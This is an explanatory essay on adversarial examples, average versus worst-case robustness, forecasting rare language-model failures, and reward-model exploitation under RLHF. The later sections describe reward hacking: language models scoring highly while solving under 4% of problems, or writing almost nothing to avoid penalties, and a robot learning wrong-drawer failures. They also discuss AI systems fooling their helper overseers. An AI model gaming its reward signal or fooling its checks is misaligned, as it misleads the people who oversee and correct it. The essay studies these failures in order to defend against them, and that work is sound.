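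Some people search for a model's errors for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted its mistakes on Twitter. These users, who presumably had no training in machine learning, had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

If each try is independent and fails to find an error with probability 1 − μ, the chance of at least one error in k tries is

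1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ ≈ 1 − e^(−kμ).

At an error rate of one in a million, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one error in a thousand tries, a 9.5% chance in a hundred thousand and a 63% chance in a million. To bring the chance for a million tries down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the error rate to one in a hundred million. Each halving of the error rate only doubles the number of tries an attacker needs.

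The generalisation view works best when the attacker tries inputs at random. A lower error rate slows this attacker in exact proportion, and an ordinary test can measure that rate until errors become too rare to count. An attacker who uses gradients isn't slowed in the same way. On the spheres, such attacks reliably found errors even when the error rate was below 10⁻⁸, where a random search would need at least 69 million attempts for an even chance of finding one.

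The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but sending the same picture to the same classifier a million times yields the same answer each time. A service can also limit k. For example, a social media site might ban a user after one forbidden upload, which could protect it better than a modest improvement in its classifier. But the formula can understate the risk, because it counts only the first success. Goodfellow objected that an attacker who finds a repeatable error can keep using it.

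Goodfellow's formula for expected accuracy also explains how a defended model can be the wrong choice no matter how often attackers are present, as one was in the comparison Goodfellow cited. Suppose three models score 95%, 84% and 80% on ordinary inputs, and 0%, 40% and 60% under attack. When attackers send 20% of inputs, the first and third models both have an expected accuracy of 76%, and the second has 75.2%. The first model is best if attackers send a smaller share, and the third is best if they send a larger one. The second model is therefore never the best choice, even though it beats the third on ordinary inputs and the first under attack.

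If attackers use the test set attack, they submit ordinary inputs, so the model with the best accuracy on ordinary inputs is the best choice, however many attackers there are.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Many uses of AI need something stricter than average accuracy but have no attacker. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, proposed a measure for them, the statistically robust risk. For each input x with label y, we draw random altered copies x′ from a distribution p(x′|x), average the loss over the copies, and then average over the inputs:

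average over (x, y) of [ average over x′ of L(x′, y) ].

If the copies are all identical to x, this is the ordinary loss. Replacing the inner average with a maximum over all allowed changes gives the loss under attack.

Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, which contain random noise that varies between hospitals. Suppose adversarial training makes the network right on every altered copy of 80% of the images, but it is wrong on half of the noisy copies of the other 20%. It is then right on 90% of noisy images. A network that is right on 95% of them would be better for patients, even if it got some altered copy of nearly every image wrong and so had a lower worst-case score.

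In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on measures of this kind, using 229 models and seven datasets. They define the probabilistic robustness of a correctly classified image as the chance that it is still classified correctly after a random change. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The last two columns leave out images that the network misclassified before any change.

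| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Still right, random changes up to 0.03 | Still right, random changes up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network shows most clearly how much the search matters. Random changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, roughly the usual 8/255, left 97.6% of its correct answers intact, while AutoAttack left none. Training on noise improved the first figure but not the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also produces probabilistic robustness, but that the reverse does not hold. They cautiously suggest that separate training methods for random changes may have little practical use.

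"For free" is too generous, because the measure ignores images that the network misclassified before any noise was added. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the accuracy on all images, not counting any errors that the noise happens to correct. For changes of up to 0.03, this is 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the noise-trained one and only 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. For changes of up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network does best, with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for the noise-trained network and 44.6% for the ordinary one. The ordinary and noise-trained networks are better choices for someone who expects only mild random noise.

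An average over random changes can also hide individual images that fail often. PRBench therefore includes the share of correctly classified images for which at least 99% of the randomly changed copies are also classified correctly. For changes of up to 0.03, this share was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% after adversarial training.

### Forecasting rare failures

Language models add another source of chance, since the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to answer billions a day, so a failure that never occurred in testing may soon occur in use.

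To predict such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that a model refuses a hundred times out of a hundred may still succeed once in ten thousand. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

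1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the formula for repeated tries with a different probability for each try. If each of a hundred thousand prompts has a one in a hundred thousand chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. But a few bad prompts usually contribute much of the risk, so the team tried to predict how bad the worst ones would be.

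They found that for the highest-risk prompts, −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred typically has −ln p = 10, which makes p about 0.005%, and the worst in a thousand has −ln p = 5, which makes p about 0.7%. If the pattern continues, −ln p is 2.5 for the worst in ten thousand and 1.25 for the worst in a hundred thousand, so p rises to about 8% and then 29%. The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extrapolates to larger numbers of prompts.

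The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. In a more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from the model, it correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

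Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who can buy either many prompts from a cheap model or at most a tenth as many from a better one. In one case, they correctly forecast that ten times as many prompts from the cheaper model would include a more dangerous prompt than any from the better model.

These forecasts extend ordinary testing far into the tail and give the generalisation view a practical tool for very rare errors, which it otherwise lacks. But they are reliable only if future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. That condition fails when an attacker adapts to the model's answers or when users find new uses for the model. According to Jones and colleagues, deliberate searches for failures can find some that are too rare ever to come up in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

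### When training does the searching

A reward model scores the outputs of another system, usually after learning from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training searches for high-scoring answers, so it will favour any bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, even though nobody has set out to attack the reward model.

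FAR.AI makes this the centre of its argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system, meaning getting it to do what its developers intend, rely on helper systems to train it or check it. If the helpers are as easy to fool as other neural networks, the main system may learn to fool them. It need not be clever to do so, because the methods that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they defeat. FAR.AI rated five approaches by judgement, not measurement:

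| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation: the system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification: a model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
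| Auditing: tools test or inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive column matters most. In the first two rows, training directly rewards a higher score from the helper. A system that copies demonstrations gets no reward for fooling anyone, though it is also unlikely to become much better than the people it copies. An audit doesn't reward the system directly either, but developers rarely discard an expensive model after one failed check. They adjust the training and try again. If a flawed system had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

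FAR.AI worries less about outsiders fooling a well-aligned main system than about a helper being fooled, because a fooled helper can leave the main system with the wrong aims. It thinks a well-aligned system that can be fooled is not necessarily dangerous and might be able to repair itself.

Later experiments support the basic concern. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of three, using a reward model that scores camera images. The reward model looked accurate on the robot's early attempts, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and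 wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The 85% was misleading because most failures were easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the early failures, and successes outscored them 54% of the time, little better than chance. Successes must have outscored the other failures about 91% of the time for the average to be 85%.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard result about training that penalises a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

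old frequency × e^(score/β),

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The robot began with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. Suppose their scores were 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β were 0.5. The new frequencies would be 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score below successes, because they score far above the failures they replace.

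The team also tested this explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. From the robot's attempts before training, they correctly predicted in which of three arrangements it would learn to stack the decoy. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and removed them in the other two. As a targeted repair, the team scored each attempt again on images redrawn with the irrelevant objects back in their original places. This kept the gain in successes and nearly eliminated the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

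Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, varied the strength of the search for errors in reward models that score each step of a mathematical argument. Rewording a solution should not change its scores, and it hardly did. They then used gradients to find 100 word fragments that would raise the scores of faulty solutions when added to them. For the smallest reward model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same fragments also raised scores on new problems. The average reached only 0.35 for a larger model from the same family. The attack failed completely on a third model, from another developer, whose scores fell.

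The third kind of search was reinforcement learning. Language models trained on the reward scores alone reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Language models also exploited the reward model that had resisted the gradient search, by learning to write almost nothing and so avoid mistakes. Resistance to one search is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. The language model in these experiments was small and the problems came from a difficult competition, which may have made cheating much easier to learn than mathematics. A more capable model might have gained more from solving the problems.

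### Is an optimiser an adversary?

Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is a target. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a LessWrong post, argues that the comparison is superficial, because an adversary looks for inputs on which a model does badly, while an AI system choosing its own actions looks for ones with a high score, which may or may not be mistakes. If the system does choose a mistaken action, the problem is ordinary error or distribution shift.

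Errors can do more harm when an adversary searches for them than when a system runs into them while looking for the best action. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 actions, and each action's score is its true value plus an error, both independent standard normal numbers. The action with the highest score will have a true value of about 2.3 on average and an error of the same size. The system overestimates the action's value, but its choice is still excellent. An adversary picking from the same list would take the action with the largest error, about 3.2 on average, and that action's true value would average 0, no better than a random choice.

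The example favours the optimiser, because large errors are no more common than large true values. If a few bad actions have enormous errors, they will get the highest scores, and optimising will have much the same result as attacking. This is close to what happened to Tiwari's language models. The robot was an intermediate case, since it improved at its task while becoming worse in another way.

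John_Maxwell also argues that removing all adversarial examples would require perfect accuracy on every problem, and that this is too much to ask of a research field. If one model is right 99% of the time and another is right 99.9% of the time, with unrelated errors, someone who has both can search for inputs on which they disagree. The first model will be wrong in about 10 of every 11 disagreements, so the search yields a steady supply of its errors.

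A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that the argument proves too much. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats has an error, but no picture that anyone is likely to start from is near it. John_Maxwell replied that any input an attacker can use counts. Robustness does require perfect accuracy against an attacker who can send any input, as John_Maxwell says, but not against one who must stay close to a given input, which is the case Gurkenglas describes. On MNIST, for instance, the half-space of errors was far from most digits.

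John_Maxwell proposed replacing adversarial examples with a game in which a program receives examples of an unknown function and must find an input where the function is high. The program's score is the gap between the function's true maximum and its value at the chosen input. Most inputs would have negative values, to reflect that most things a powerful system could do would be harmful, and the program could decline to choose. Luo and colleagues' experiment is similar in that they optimised against an imperfect score and then measured what actually happened. It revealed a fault that ordinary accuracy did not show, without anyone searching for the worst case.

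John_Maxwell's distinction therefore holds best when optimisation is mild and the errors are modest, and it breaks down as training against a fixed reward model continues. In the statistical terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that is accurate on the outputs it learned from may still perform badly on the outputs of the system it trains. A system that knew how its developers would check it, and had its own reasons to pass, would be an adversary in the full sense. FAR.AI's more serious scenarios concern such systems, and neither the robot nor Tiwari's language models are evidence about them.

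### Living with helpers that make mistakes

FAR.AI suggests either making the helpers more robust or designing alignment methods that still work when some helpers fail. It prefers the second approach, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment, because many researchers have worked on robustness with modest results and few have worked on fault tolerance.

One such method is to keep correcting the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised persistently, and training collapsed. The paper proposes that, as the language model changes, the reward model should be updated so that its errors do not persist for long.

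A commenter on FAR.AI's essay thought its concern about RLHF was largely answered, because a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current system gives, and people can correct it as those answers change. On this view, poor robustness only means that more human feedback is needed. The reply was that the extra feedback could be enormous if people had to correct most of the mistakes one at a time. Correction also fails where people cannot recognise the mistake. The disagreement is partly about how much feedback is needed, and RLHF's wide use suggests that the amount has been manageable for ordinary tasks.

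Other proposals in the essay reduce how much the system searches for errors. Developers can penalise a system for moving far from its starting behaviour, as the robot's training did. They can return it to an earlier version each time they improve the helper, so that it doesn't keep habits learned from old mistakes. They can also keep auditing tools out of training, so that the system doesn't get the repeated tries that make rare errors easy to find.

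FAR.AI also suggests using several helpers of different kinds, in the hope that at least one will notice a problem. If three checks each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether alignment techniques fail independently or share the same failures. FAR.AI warns that attacks often transfer from one model to another, and that a system could combine attacks on several helpers. It therefore recommends checks that work in quite different ways, such as testing a system's behaviour and inspecting its internal workings.
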